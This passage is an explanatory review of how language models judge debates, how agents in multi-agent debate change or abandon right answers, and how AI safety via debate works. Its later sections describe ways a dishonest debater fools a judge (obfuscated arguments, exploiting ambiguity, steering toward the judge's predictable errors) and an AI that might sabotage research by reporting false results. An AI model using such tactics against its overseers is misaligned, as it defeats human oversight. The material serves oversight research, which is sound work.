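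The strong models ranked the speeches much as people did but gave lower scores, especially to the machine-made ones. Qwen2.5-72B and the human raters both gave the human speeches about 4, but the model gave speeches by GPT-2, a language model from 2019, about 1.5, almost two points less than the raters did. This might not matter to a user who needs a ranking, but many more speeches would fall below a pass mark set by people if a model scored them.

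The wide range of quality probably made the ranking easier, because expert speeches are not hard to tell apart from GPT-2 speeches. The arguments in the GRASP debates, by contrast, all came from modern models. When Sternlicht and colleagues had GPT-4.1 write new speeches, five of the best judges rated them above the experts' speeches. No people rated the new speeches, so the higher ratings could be due to their tidier paragraphs, compared with transcribed talk, as much as to better arguing.

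An opening speech also has no earlier speeches to answer. A judge doesn't have to notice that a later speaker refuted its second point, or that a fourth speaker defended it. Sternlicht and colleagues acknowledge this and describe judging debates with several turns as an open challenge.

### Adding a graph to a model's verdict

Several systems use an argument graph to improve a model's decision, but they differ partly in where the arguments come from. ArgLLM has a model generate arguments for and against a claim and then scores the claim with a graded formula. *ARGORA* (2026) has model "experts" argue for or against a main claim and then respond to each other's arguments. Qnt-Arg, which Han and colleagues built for their six debate datasets, takes its arguments from the people who spoke in the debates.

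Qnt-Arg evaluates a yes-or-no claim about the outcome, such as "the For side wins this debate". DeepSeek-V4-Flash plays each speaker in turn and writes one argument for or against the claim. In a second round, it writes two more for each speaker, one supporting and one attacking an argument from the first round. It then rates every argument and every link. A weighted version of DF-QuAD computes the claim's final score, and the system answers yes if that score is at least 0.5.

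The claim's starting weight comes from a separate decision model, Perplexity's Decider, which reads the debate and returns a probability instead of text. The table shows each method's accuracy over 2,186 questions, using both rounds of arguments for methods that have them.

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek, one direct answer | 74.38% |
| DeepSeek, majority of five answers | 76.44% |
| Decider alone | 76.99% |
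| ArgLLM | 64.64% |
| Qnt-Arg, claim starts at 0.5 | 74.75% |
| Qnt-Arg, claim starts at DeepSeek's own estimate | 75.30% |
| DeepSeek given Qnt-Arg's graph and ratings as text | 75.07% |
| Qnt-Arg, claim starts at Decider's estimate | 78.41% |

With a neutral start, the graph did barely better than asking DeepSeek directly, so most of the gain over a direct answer depends on Decider. Adding the graph to Decider's estimate improved accuracy by 1.42 points, or 31 more correct answers. Judging by the scores on each dataset, 22 of the 31 came from the Supreme Court cases, where a majority vote of five plain answers did better (83.6% against 81.0%). On the audience-voted debates and the Wikipedia deletion discussions, Qnt-Arg scored the same as Decider alone.

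The graph helped mainly where Decider's confidence was low. Where that confidence was 0.8 or more, Qnt-Arg corrected 25 errors and introduced 33. It must therefore have gained a net 39 correct answers on the remaining 900 or so questions. One question it corrected was about a debate on performance-enhancing drugs in sport, in which the For side won over more of the audience. Decider gave that outcome a probability of 0.385. Two rebuttals weakened two of the arguments against it, and this reinstatement raised the final score from 0.492 to 0.526, just enough to correct the answer.

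Decider's estimates may be less independent of language models than its design suggests. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared Decider and a similar product, Jev, with ordinary language models on grading work against set criteria, and found that the two kinds of judge tend to make the same errors.

DeepSeek did worse when it received the whole graph, the ratings and Decider's estimate as text than when the formula combined them. This supports GRASP's approach of having models make small judgments and a formula combine them. ArgLLM's poor result shows that a formula can't make up for unsuitable arguments. Even without Decider or separate ratings for links, Qnt-Arg scored 72.37%, nearly 8 points more than ArgLLM. The main remaining difference between the two is that Qnt-Arg's arguments came from the speakers' points of view.

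Still, Qnt-Arg does not reconstruct the debate. DeepSeek may add reasons that no speaker gave, and each argument it writes has only one target, so the graph is a tree even if one argument addressed several others in the real debate. Qnt-Arg also predicts outcomes such as a shift in audience opinion, rather than which side has the better case.

Han and colleagues had mixed results when they used graphs to check facts. Their system for this task treats each piece of retrieved evidence as an argument, lets more credible items attack less credible ones that contradict them, and tells the model which items grounded semantics accepts. With ten items of evidence, grounded semantics accepted all ten in 73% to 94% of cases, depending on the dataset, so in those cases the graph did not help the model choose between them.

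After seeing this, they added a filter that uses the graph only when it rejects something. The filtered system beat the same model reading the evidence without a graph in all six settings, by 0.17 to 3.08 points. Without the filter, the system did worse than the plain model in four of the six. ArgRAG, an earlier system that scores the claim using a graph of the evidence, did worse than the plain model in all six, by 3 to 16 points.

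## Language models as participants in group debate

The models in the experiments above read debates that others had written. In a multi-agent debate, the models, called agents, write the arguments themselves, and each can change its answer after reading the others. An agent can therefore fail in ways that a reader cannot. For example, it may understand an objection and still abandon a right answer because every other agent disagrees. In the experiments with the best controls, agents changed many answers even when they reconsidered alone, and seeing the other agents' reasoning had little effect beyond that of seeing their answers.

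### How a group debate runs

Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025), in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, follow the usual procedure:

1. Each agent answers the question alone and explains its reasoning.
2. Each agent receives the question again, together with its own last response and those of all the others, and writes an updated response.
3. The agents repeat the second step for a fixed number of rounds, in this case two.
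4. The most common answer in the last round becomes the group's answer.

In the second step, the researchers prompt agents to use the others' reasoning "as additional advice". Agents don't have to defend an answer or identify the argument that led them to change it. These debates can branch because one response can relate to several others, but nobody maps those connections, and the researchers score only the answers.

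The fair baseline for a debate is a vote on the models' first answers, because pooling answers helps even without discussion. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, one copy of Llama 3.1 8B got 76.4% right. Three copies got 87.6% by voting on their first answers and 84.2% by voting after a debate. The debate score was nearly eight points above that of a single copy, but this gain came from pooling answers, and the discussion lowered accuracy by about three points.

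### Right answers lost in discussion

Wynn and colleagues put GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, all small models from 2023 and 2024, into groups of three. Besides GSM8K, they used CommonsenseQA, which tests everyday knowledge, and MMLU, which covers 57 academic and professional subjects. Each group answered 100 random questions per task, and they repeated this five times. The table shows the percentage of questions the group's vote got right before and after debating.

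| Group | CommonsenseQA | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 GPT | 75.6 → 74.8 | 81.4 → 82.2 | 94.0 → 94.4 |
| 3 Llama | 63.0 → 58.6 | 61.6 → 57.8 | 87.6 → 84.2 |
| 3 Mistral | 44.4 → 39.4 | 33.6 → 24.4 | 43.6 → 46.4 |
| 2 GPT, 1 Llama | 74.8 → 74.0 | 82.6 → 81.0 | 93.6 → 94.6 |
| 2 GPT, 1 Mistral | 74.6 → 72.4 | 82.8 → 80.8 | 93.4 → 93.0 |
| 2 Llama, 1 Mistral | 58.2 → 50.2 | 51.8 → 43.6 | 82.6 → 75.8 |
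| 1 GPT, 2 Llama | 66.2 → 64.4 | 65.0 → 68.0 | 88.4 → 92.8 |
| 1 GPT, 2 Mistral | 62.4 → 59.4 | 65.8 → 58.8 | 90.2 → 87.8 |
| 1 Llama, 2 Mistral | 53.4 → 46.8 | 40.0 → 28.0 | 61.0 → 64.8 |
| One of each | 66.6 → 65.4 | 57.8 → 63.4 | 86.8 → 90.2 |

Accuracy fell in 21 of the 30 comparisons, including all ten on CommonsenseQA. Many of the changes are small compared with the standard errors of one to four points.

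Wynn and colleagues stress that debate can lower accuracy even when stronger agents outnumber weaker ones. Their evidence comes mainly from the groups of two Llamas and one Mistral, which lost seven or eight points on every task, about twice as much as groups of three Llamas. When two copies of GPT-4o-mini debated one weaker model, accuracy never changed by more than 2.2 points. A stronger agent in the minority sometimes helped. A group of one GPT-4o-mini and two Llamas gained 4.4 points on GSM8K and reached 92.8%, although GPT-4o-mini alone scored 93.2%.

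The researchers also tracked individual agents and found that more answers changed from right to wrong than from wrong to right. Agents that had kept a right answer in the first round of debate abandoned it more often in the second. This doesn't show that an agent is easier to mislead than to correct, because an agent that starts with 90% of its answers right has nine times as many right answers to change as wrong ones.

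Agents were most likely to abandon a right answer when no other agent shared it, which suggests social pressure. To counter this, the researchers told agents that they would receive a payoff for each correct answer and should maximise the total. This did not significantly reduce the harmful changes, which in many cases became more frequent.

### Three reasons for changing an answer

Suppose an agent works out that a sum comes to 12, sees that two other agents answered 15, and switches to 15. It may have lost track of an argument, for instance by forgetting its own reason for 12. It may have understood the arguments but deferred to the majority. Or its answer may have been unstable and would have changed if someone had just asked again. Wynn and colleagues had no condition in which agents answered again without seeing the others' answers, so their counts of changed answers mix all three cases.

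Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, supplied that control. Five copies of GPT-4o answered 4,900 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and the analysis covers 1,040 questions on which they disagreed. Each copy answered each of these again in three separate conditions, always starting from its first answer:

- With no information about the others, it changed 37.0% of its answers.
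- With the others' answers but not their reasons, it changed 46.9%.
- With the others' answers and reasoning, it changed 50.6%.

The researchers count a change as conformity only if the agent kept its answer when it reconsidered alone and then switched to another agent's answer after seeing the other agents' answers without their reasons. The table sorts all 5,200 cases, one for each pairing of an agent with a question.

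| What the agent did | Cases | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Wrong to another wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changed when it reconsidered alone | 1,923 | 452 | 727 | 744 |
| Held alone, then adopted an answer it saw | 960 | 295 | 349 | 316 |
| Held until it saw reasoning, then adopted an answer | 487 | 166 | 146 | 175 |
| Kept its answer throughout | 1,687 | – | – | – |
| Other patterns | 143 | – | – | – |

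Conformity in this sense occurred in 29.3% of the 3,277 cases where no other agent shared the agent's answer. It corrected slightly more errors than it introduced.

However, a single reconsideration is a weak test of stability, because some of the 960 answers might have changed by chance if the agent had reconsidered alone a second time. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, two identical requests for a first answer gave different results 22.4% of the time, even though the researchers had set the model's randomness to zero. The wording of the request also mattered. When the researchers showed the model its earlier answer, it changed 8.8% of answers if told to "answer again" and 16.7% if told to "reconsider", perhaps because "reconsider" implies a mistake.

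The effect of being the only agent with a given answer is also ambiguous. Among agents that were right and had kept their answer when alone, 68.4% adopted a wrong answer when none of the other four agreed with them, compared with 6.3% when three did. But the agents were copies of one model, so an answer that none of the others gave is probably one the model seldom gives, and it might well change without any pressure.

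A further experiment by Hao and colleagues avoids this problem. They took 250 cases in which an agent had answered wrongly on its own, and chose the four answers it would see next, again without reasons. The agent ended up right 5.6% of the time when none of the four answers was right, 14.0% when one was, 61.2% when two were and 89.2% when three were. The question and the agent's starting answer stayed the same, so the difference must come from the answers shown. This is good evidence that agents are swayed by how many peers give an answer. That may be reasonable, since the majority view of capable peers is usually some evidence of the right answer.

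In *Unanimity Without Persuasion*, Shu (2026) ran similar controls with seven models from different companies. The models judged whether computer programs were correct. The table shows how often all seven agreed on the 280 programs that received usable verdicts in every condition.

| Condition | Unanimous |
|---|---|
| First verdicts | 43.2% |
| After a careful second look, alone | 83.6% |
| After seeing random verdicts with stock reasons | 78.2% |
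| After seeing the others' real verdicts | 89.6% |
| After seeing the others' verdicts and reasoning | 93.9% |

Most of the agreement formed without any contact between the models. Seeing random verdicts slowed agreement and seeing real ones helped it, so the models did respond to what they saw. Shu also reports that 96.3% of changes after real debate were to the majority verdict the model had seen. This is not strong evidence of deference, because there were only two possible verdicts, so a dissenter who changed for any reason would join the majority.

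In one transcript, a model that had caught a bug deferred to the majority and withdrew its objection. It wrote, "The majority of reviewers correctly identified this as a correct implementation," and gave no argument about the code.

The 280 programs were easier than average because Shu had to drop any program for which a model's verdict was unreadable, which happened most often with disputed programs. The balance between instability and deference varies widely between models. In the experiments by Hao and colleagues, DeepSeek-V4-Flash changed 11.9% of its answers when it reconsidered alone, while Qwen3-Plus changed 74.1%. Qwen3-Plus changed only 47.8% when it saw the others' answers, so seeing them seems to have made it more stable.

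### Failures traced through transcripts

In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026) looked for the point at which debates go wrong. Groups of open-weight models, mostly with three, five or seven members, debated questions in medicine, finance, ethics, programming and other fields, usually for up to five rounds. Some groups could look up evidence, and some had a supervisor. Of 7,300 runs, 3,543 ended with a wrong answer, and the researchers studied the 3,211 of these that had lasted more than one round.

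The researchers recorded every agent's answer, confidence and reasoning after each round. A language model then summarized each failed debate on a card that listed how the agents' answers changed, which errors appeared in which round, and the passages that supported this reading. The researchers used these cards to define six classes of failure, and one debate can fall into several classes.

| Class | Typical failure | All failed debates | Failed, six datasets | Successful, six datasets |
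|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recovery | Agents keep a wrong framing after a correction | 94.9% | 94% | 37% |
| Consensus | Agents agree before anyone has checked the answer | 83.4% | 93% | 51% |
| Coordination | A moderator picks the wrong answer | 53.0% | 53% | 14% |
| Tools and evidence | Agents ignore or cannot find a relevant result | 44.5% | 38% | 39% |
| Reasoning | An agent misreads the question or guesses | 43.3% | 35% | 35% |
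| Communication | Agents challenge weak reasoning too feebly | – | 18% | 35% |

The last two columns leave out the programming tasks and compare the failures with a sample of 500 successful debates. Reasoning errors were equally common in failed and successful debates, and 91.2% of the successful debates contained some error. The researchers conclude that groups succeed more by recovering from mistakes than by avoiding them.

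This is plausible, but the figure of 94.9% is less informative than it looks. A group that heard a correction and still ended with a wrong answer failed to recover almost by definition. The labelling prompt for failed debates was also written on the assumption that something had gone wrong, while the prompt for successful ones left out the outcome. Pitre and colleagues think this difference explains why communication errors seem more common in successful debates, and they interpret only the large gaps. On a sample that people also labelled, the labels match human judgement fairly well, with an F1 of 0.91 for the classes.

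Some of the finer labels correspond to the three explanations. Agents agreed because others agreed, without checking, in 32.8% of failed debates. In 24.6%, the group's answer drifted for no clear reason. In 15.4%, agents failed to use a correction, contradiction or test result that somebody had raised. A transcript can't show whether they overlooked it or read it and dismissed it. Without a control in which agents work alone, it also can't show whether the other agents contributed to the drift.

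In the same data, accuracy rose overall during debate, from 38.7% for the first majority to 55.8% for the final answer. The group recovered in about a third of the debates where the first majority was wrong, and lost the right answer in about one in eleven of those where it was right. On the medical questions, accuracy rose from 7.2% to 63.0%, but part of that gain may come from agents finally giving an answer, since they often reasoned without committing to one. On the ethics questions, debate did more harm than good.

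Minorities that started with the right answer did badly in large groups. With three agents, such a minority brought the group to the right answer in 7.9% of debates and failed to do so in 11.4%. With seven agents, the figures were 2.5% and 17.7%. Access to evidence mattered much more than the number of agents. On two sets of questions that require combining several facts, looking up sources cut the failure rate from 74.6% to 36.4%, while going from three agents to seven made no significant difference.

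### Whether agents follow each other's arguments

There is little direct evidence about how often debating agents lose track of an argument. The obvious test would be to ask agents to restate an objection or identify its flaw, but neither Hao and colleagues nor Shu did this. Confusion over who is answering whom, a common problem in group chats, matters less in these debates because all the agents answer the same question.

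The closest thing to a group debate is an experiment in which Hao and colleagues varied the support a single peer gave for a wrong answer. They used 500 cases chosen because GPT-4o seemed easy to mislead on them, so the rates don't describe ordinary debates. Each model was first given a right answer, presented as its own earlier answer. The table shows how often each model then switched to the wrong answer.

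| What the peer offered | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Qwen3-Plus |
|---|---|---|---|
| The answer alone | 64.4% | 20.0% | 23.4% |
| A claim that it was correct | 64.8% | 23.8% | 37.8% |
| General remarks that solved nothing | 78.2% | 11.8% | 36.4% |
| A plausible but wrong argument | 87.0% | 37.2% | 54.4% |

The peer's wording made a difference, so the models were not only counting votes. Empty remarks swayed DeepSeek-V4-Flash less than a bare claim did, so it must have taken in some of the content. All three models were most vulnerable to wrong arguments about the actual question. They seem to have followed these arguments well enough to be persuaded but not to find the flaw. The wrong arguments were also longer than the other messages, and length alone may have had some effect.

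Extra text can also destabilise an agent's answer, whatever the text argues. *The Cost of Consensus* (2026) tested this in groups of ten copies of a small model by replacing the other agents' arguments with reasoning from unrelated problems. If irrelevant text harms answers as much as real arguments do, neither deference nor persuasion can be the cause. The paper distinguishes conformity from what it calls contextual fragility, in which the others' reasoning destabilises a correct answer. The highest rate of fragility it measured was 70.0%. It concludes that small models of the same kind do better by correcting themselves in isolation.

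Longer debates between newer models provide only weak evidence that models forget earlier arguments. In *Do LLM Debates Repeat Arguments Differently Across Languages?*, Lai (2026) had GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Mistral Large 3 hold eight-turn debates, and measured how closely each claim resembled the most similar earlier one. Resemblance increased as the debates went on. The models may have forgotten what had already been said, but a rebuttal also resembles the claim it answers, and a late claim has more earlier ones to match.

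### Debate against voting at equal cost

Debate uses more computation than a single vote because agents answer several times and read a growing amount of text. Hao and colleagues measured accuracy and computation over all 4,900 questions. Models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

| Method | Accuracy | Tokens per question |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 75.13% | 700 |
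| Five agents vote | 76.22% | 3,500 |
| Five agents reconsider alone, then vote | 77.35% | 4,469 |
| Five agents see each other's answers, then vote | 77.18% | 4,522 |
| Five agents see answers and reasoning, then vote | 77.35% | 7,019 |

On the disputed questions, reasoning raised the share of correct individual answers from 42.2% after reconsidering alone to 45.9%. The group vote was no more accurate, because full debate made 107 group answers right and another 107 wrong compared with reconsidering alone. Full debate also used 57% more tokens.

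Other studies compare debate with self-consistency, which samples many answers from one model and takes the most common. *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026) tested 23 small models in debates with three agents and three rounds. Debate beat a single agent by 3.3 points on GSM8K, 6.6 on MMLU and 5.7 on CommonsenseQA. Compared with nine independent samples, the same number as the responses in a debate, debate had no advantage on GSM8K or MMLU and scored 2.3 points lower on CommonsenseQA. *Think More or Read More?* (2026) made 980 comparisons in which both methods used the same number of tokens. Self-consistency did at least as well as debate in 93% of them, and debate did significantly better in 0.5%. The gap was widest when the token limit was low, because debaters use some of their tokens to read each other's responses, and it nearly disappeared when the limit was high.

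Some results favour debate. In *MADIAVE* (2025), two copies of GPT-4o debated for five rounds to infer product attributes that a listing doesn't state outright. They beat a majority vote of ten separate answers, especially on the harder cases. Both methods made ten calls to the model, but the debaters had more text to read, so the amount of computation was not quite equal. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) describes a workshop study in which debate scored 1.3 points higher than self-consistency at equal running time, a difference within the margin of error. In the same study, no arrangement of an 8-billion-parameter model matched a single answer from the 70-billion-parameter model of the same family.

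Debate may be worthwhile in some cases even if it helps little on average. *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (2026) found that debate did slightly better than voting on average, with many wins and losses cancelling out. It is hard to tell in advance where debate will do better. Hao and colleagues could predict fairly well which agents would adopt another's answer, but not whether doing so would help. When they prompted the 20% of agents most likely to switch answers to think independently, both good and bad changes became rarer, and accuracy did not detectably improve.

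Debate can only correct an agent if another agent in the group has a better answer. Among agents whose answer was wrong and shared by no peer, 49.2% had no peer with the right answer. Mixing different models may make a right answer more likely to come up. In *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, mixed teams overturned 63.7% of wrong initial majorities, compared with 42.9% for teams of identical models. But a different model can also introduce worse answers, as in the groups of Llama and Mistral, and the group then needs some way other than majority voting to tell better answers from worse ones.

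## How oversight by debate reduces an argument tree to one path

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) starts from the problem that a hard question might involve more arguments than anyone could read. It proposes a game in which two debaters, which know the arguments, pick out a single line of dispute for the judge to examine, so the judge does not have to follow the whole argument graph. Most of the work that models did badly in the ranking experiment therefore falls to the debaters instead of the judge.

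### One line of dispute

Each debater chooses and states an answer to the question, and both may choose the same one. They then take turns making short statements, and the judge decides which of them said the most true and useful things. One debater's win is the other's loss. The plan was to train the debaters by having a model play against itself, as chess and Go programs do.

In an example from the paper, Alice and Bob debate where a traveller should go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Alice replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an express service takes only two weeks. They never discuss beaches or the weather. If Alice had switched to Hawaii on her second turn, she would have lost, because switching concedes that Bali is better than Alaska.

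The full set of points and counterpoints forms a tree, and the debate follows one path through it. Irving and colleagues argue that when both players are strong, one path is evidence about the whole tree, because each player could have taken a better line if one existed. They compare the judge to a beginner watching two Go champions. The beginner can't evaluate the moves but can count the score at the end. The scheme works only if lying is harder than refuting a lie, and they describe whether this is true as an empirical question.

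The bridge debate shows how this works on an argument graph. One debater proposes the bridge. The opponent could object to the cost, but the remark about tolls would answer that. A good opponent objects instead that the site floods, which nobody can answer, so the debate ends. After hearing only the proposal and the flooding objection, the judge rejects the bridge, which is also the result under grounded semantics.

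Perfect players would reach the grounded verdict on any loop-free graph of attacks, because grounded semantics accepts an argument exactly when its defender has a winning reply to every attack. But the path doesn't produce a ranking or a QuAD score. The verdict also depends on the opponent's choice, so the bridge wins if the opponent carelessly objects to the cost.

### The arithmetic of a path

Suppose a debater supports a claim with three sub-claims, supports each of those with three more, and continues for five levels. The tree has 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 243 end points and a total of 363 sub-claims. The judge sees five steps, and at each one the debater lists three sub-claims and the opponent disputes one. The judge therefore reads 15 sub-claims and has to check only the last one disputed. With ten levels, the tree would have 59,049 end points, but the judge would see only ten steps.

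If the top claim is false, and its three sub-claims would together prove it, then at least one of them must be false. The opponent disputes a false one, and the same reasoning applies to the three sub-claims below that one. The opponent's fifth choice is a false end point that is simple enough for the judge to check.

Irving and colleagues illustrate this with a count of prime numbers. In a small version of their example, a debater claims there are seven primes from 1 to 16, when there are six. The debater has to give a count for each half of the range, and the opponent picks the half with the wrong count.

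| Range in dispute | Debater's count | True count | Debater's counts for the halves | Opponent disputes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–16 | 7 | 6 | 1–8: 4; 9–16: 3 | 9–16 |
| 9–16 | 3 | 2 | 9–12: 1; 13–16: 2 | 13–16 |
| 13–16 | 2 | 1 | 13–14: 1; 15–16: 1 | 15–16 |
| 15–16 | 1 | 0 | 15: prime; 16: not prime | 15 |

The judge sees that 15 is 3 × 5 and rules against the debater. The judge had to check some additions and one number out of sixteen. For numbers up to a million, about twenty halvings would be enough.

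Irving and colleagues also prove that, with perfect debaters, a judge limited to polynomial-time checks can settle any problem in PSPACE. This class contains the problems a computer can solve with a manageable amount of memory, however long it takes. A judge who only checks a single proposed answer is limited to NP, the problems whose solutions are quick to verify. They call this an analogy because it assumes debaters with unlimited computing power and a judge who never makes a mistake.

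One path can represent the whole tree only if the judge can assess its end point without the rest of the debate. Irving and colleagues imagine a debate of 100 statements in which the judge can understand only three consecutive statements at a time. In theory such a judge is good enough, since a beginner can check a game of Go move by move, but Irving and colleagues suspect that people restricted in this way would make more mistakes.

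The opponent must also be able to find the flaw. If only one of the 243 end points is false, an opponent who chooses at random has a 1 in 243 chance of reaching it.

Finally, the result at the end of the path has to settle the top claim. In competitive debating, a team loses marks for leaving an argument unanswered, but in oversight by debate, refuting one of the opponent's arguments is enough to win. A judge who hears one moving argument and sees a duller one refuted may still side with the debater who made both. Irving and colleagues think judges may need explicit instructions not to do this.

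### Trials with people

In 2019 and 2020, Elizabeth Barnes, Paul Christiano and colleagues tried debate with people as debaters and judges. They took questions from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short, tricky problems, such as what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble in it melts. One debater honestly defended the right answer and the other defended a worse one. They wanted judges to be right more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes of reading. They mostly worked by trying a set of rules, looking for ways to beat it and revising it, so they identified ways debates go wrong but did not measure how often this happens.

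Free-form debates did not work reliably, even with bright, motivated judges who spent about an hour on them. The dishonest debater could ignore a question, pretend not to understand it, or reply with a new one. Judges lost track of which objections had been answered, a problem that argument graphs are meant to solve. A dishonest debater who spoke first could also break the problem down in a misleading way and then fill in the parts with true statements.

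The researchers responded by building the recursion into the rules. Both debaters simultaneously gave an answer and supporting claims, then objected to each other's claims. One disputed claim became the subject of the next round, and the judge's decision on the last round settled the debate. *Debate update*, by Barnes and Christiano, lists several other problems and the fixes they devised.

| Problem | Repair |
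|---|---|
| True claims add up to a misleading picture | Each round includes a question about which answer the claims favour, and debaters can choose to dispute that |
| A debater keeps returning to the same question | Choosing where the debate goes next costs a debater part of its score |
| A debater overstates its confidence | The scoring rewards accurate probabilities |
| The answer to one question depends on another | Debaters give each probability on the assumption that the answers to the earlier questions are right |

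The third repair deals with a debater who says a claim is 99.99% certain when the right figure is 98%. A judge who picks the better prediction would favour the overconfident debater whenever the claim turns out to be true, which is 98 times in 100.

Following a single path also made ambiguity harder to detect. Suppose a debater claims that there are five primes up to 10, when there are four, and says that three are between 1 and 5 and two are between 5 and 10. If the opponent disputes the first part, the debater lists 2, 3 and 5. If the opponent disputes the second, the debater lists 5 and 7. Each list looks right, and a judge who sees only one can't tell that the debater counted 5 twice. The physics debates had the same problem with phrases such as "the iceberg's displacement", which may or may not include the air inside the ice.

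The proposed solution was cross-examination, which lets the opponent question a copy of the debater saved at the moment it made the claim. The copy doesn't know which part the opponent will dispute, so it can't adjust the claim's meaning to avoid the objection. If it puts the 5 only in the first range, the opponent disputes the second, and if it puts the 5 in both, the opponent disputes the addition. An evasive debater will give inconsistent answers, which the opponent can quote to the judge. For human debaters, who can't be copied, the researchers proposed that a teammate who had read only the earlier part of the debate should answer instead. In the theoretical model, cross-examination extends debate from PSPACE to NEXP, a class that includes problems with exponentially long proofs.

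Irving and colleagues had already measured how much committing early helps, in a test without language. Two programs argued about which handwritten digit was in an image by revealing a total of six pixels to a classifier that acted as judge. The classifier identified 59.4% of digits from six random pixels. Debate raised this to 88.9% when the program arguing for a false digit had to name it at the start, but only to 74.4% when it could change its answer. A pixel can't be false or ambiguous, so the 88.9% result is weak evidence of how well debate would work in words.

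### Flaws that neither debater can find

None of these repairs deals with an obfuscated argument, which contains a flaw that neither debater can feasibly locate. Barnes and Christiano give the example of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes. Standard tests show that it isn't prime, but they don't reveal its factors. A dishonest debater claims that the number is prime because it has no factors below some number X and none above it. The honest debater knows that one of these statements is false, but can't tell which without knowing something about the factors. As the dishonest debater splits the ranges further, the honest one has to guess each time and will almost certainly end up disputing a true statement.

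The judge can't reject every argument that a debater says contains a hidden flaw, because a dishonest debater can say this about a long honest proof. Whichever debater is honest, the judge sees a complicated argument that one debater defends and the other disputes.

Barnes and Christiano conceded that this example would probably not fool anyone, because a judge can learn that factoring is much harder than testing for primes. They were more worried about physics, where they believed they could build convincing obfuscated arguments for every question they had studied. Honest arguments were also long. Two had around 30 claims each with less than half the tree written out. The largest disagreement at an end point was between about 100% and 96%, and the judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a claim to favour the honest side.

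They also describe how a debater can defend a false claim F. The debater picks a statement A that is about 50% likely to be true, and argues that A is true and that A implies F. In formal logic, exactly one of these two claims is false, because a true A can't imply a false F, and a false A makes "A implies F" true. The debater can defend each claim in the same way with new statements, which gives four claims, one of them false. After eight rounds there are 256 claims, still with only one false, and an opponent who has to guess has a 1 in 256 chance of finding it.

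Barnes and Christiano conclude that judges can trust an argument only if a random search would expose its flaws. The argument must therefore be small or stay correct unless many of its parts are wrong. This is a much more modest hope than reaching NEXP, and it removes much of the reason for having a debate, because debaters with enough computing power to check every step of an argument could just write it all out. However, the researchers had not systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws in their physics arguments, so the problem could be less common than they feared.

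### Betting on where the flaw is

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes the rules of debate so that an honest debater doesn't have to find the flaw. One debater, the prover, makes the argument, and the other, the estimator, only assigns probabilities.

1. The prover states an answer, and the estimator gives the probability that it is right.
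2. The prover breaks the claim into sub-claims, and the estimator gives probabilities for those.
3. The prover can bet that the estimator's probability for the original claim was too high or too low. The estimator's new probabilities for the sub-claims settle the bet.
4. The prover picks one sub-claim, and they repeat the last two steps on it for higher stakes. At the bottom of the tree, human judgement settles the final bet.

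If nobody knows which one of the tree's 243 end points is false, the estimator gives each of the first three sub-claims a 1/3 chance of being false, each of the next nine a 1/9 chance, and so on down to 1/243 for each end point. A prover that bets an end point is true gains 1/243 of the stake in 242 cases out of 243 and loses 242/243 of it in the other, so it breaks even on average. In the older game, the honest debater would have had to guess the path and would have lost 242 times out of 243.

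Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest estimator can find suitable probabilities without much more computing power than the prover. But the number of sub-claims per claim, q, must be small, because the computation required includes a factor of 2 to the power 3q. That factor is 512 for three sub-claims and about a billion for ten.

The drawback is that some correct arguments now fail. Suppose an argument needs all 243 end points to be true, and they are. If an estimator gives each one an independent 99% chance of being true, it gives the conclusion only about a 9% chance. That is far too low, but the prover can show only that each estimate is off by 0.01.

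The protocol therefore guarantees a win for an honest prover only if its argument is stable. An argument is stable if, when each sub-claim has at most an ε chance of being wrong, the chance of a wrong verdict on the main claim is at most ρ × ε, where ρ is a fixed number. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a drug that two thirds of studies find effective. If a randomly chosen quarter of those favourable studies were flawed, the drug would lose its majority. Each favourable study then has a 1/4 chance of being overturned, and the verdict is certain to change, so ρ is 4.

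The number of debates needed for useful training grows roughly as ρ raised to the number of levels. If a claim requires all three of its sub-claims to be true, ρ is 3, and five levels give 243. If any two of the three would be enough and all three are true, ρ is 1.5, and five levels give about 8.

When no stable argument is available, the protocol rejects the prover's claim even if it is true. Instability therefore makes the method less useful but doesn't cause it to accept false claims. Mathematical proofs are the clearest example of unstable arguments, since one bad step can invalidate a whole proof. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that software could check proofs and debate could handle claims that rest on noisy evidence. Their guarantees hold on average over many questions, so a single debate can still reach the wrong answer. An earlier version of the paper defined stability incorrectly,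 which made its main theorem wrong, and they have since corrected it.

The new game is also less like a debate. The estimator never gives a counter-argument or explains its doubts, so a judge has no replies to follow.

### What remains for the judge

A safety case sets out the reasoning and evidence that a system is safe to use in a particular setting. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, outline one for an AI system that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research, for example by reporting false results. They argue that debate training could keep the share of dishonest answers low, and that this would be enough where a few mistakes do little harm.

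Their case needs a protocol that avoids obfuscated arguments, and evidence that the debaters are not holding back good strategies during training. It also needs people, or models that imitate them, to reward correct answers reliably enough on the questions that reach them. Their case leaves out questions that involve value judgements, and they expect people to have less systematic bias on the rest. They do not think anyone can make a strong case of this kind yet.

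Good human input may be a demanding assumption even though each question is small. Suppose a dishonest opponent in the original game is attacking a true claim, and the judge has an independent 1% chance of error at each of the 243 end points. The chance that the judge is wrong about at least one of them is about 91%. If the opponent knows which one, it can steer the debate there and win. The judge's average accuracy therefore matters less than whether the debaters can predict the judge's mistakes.

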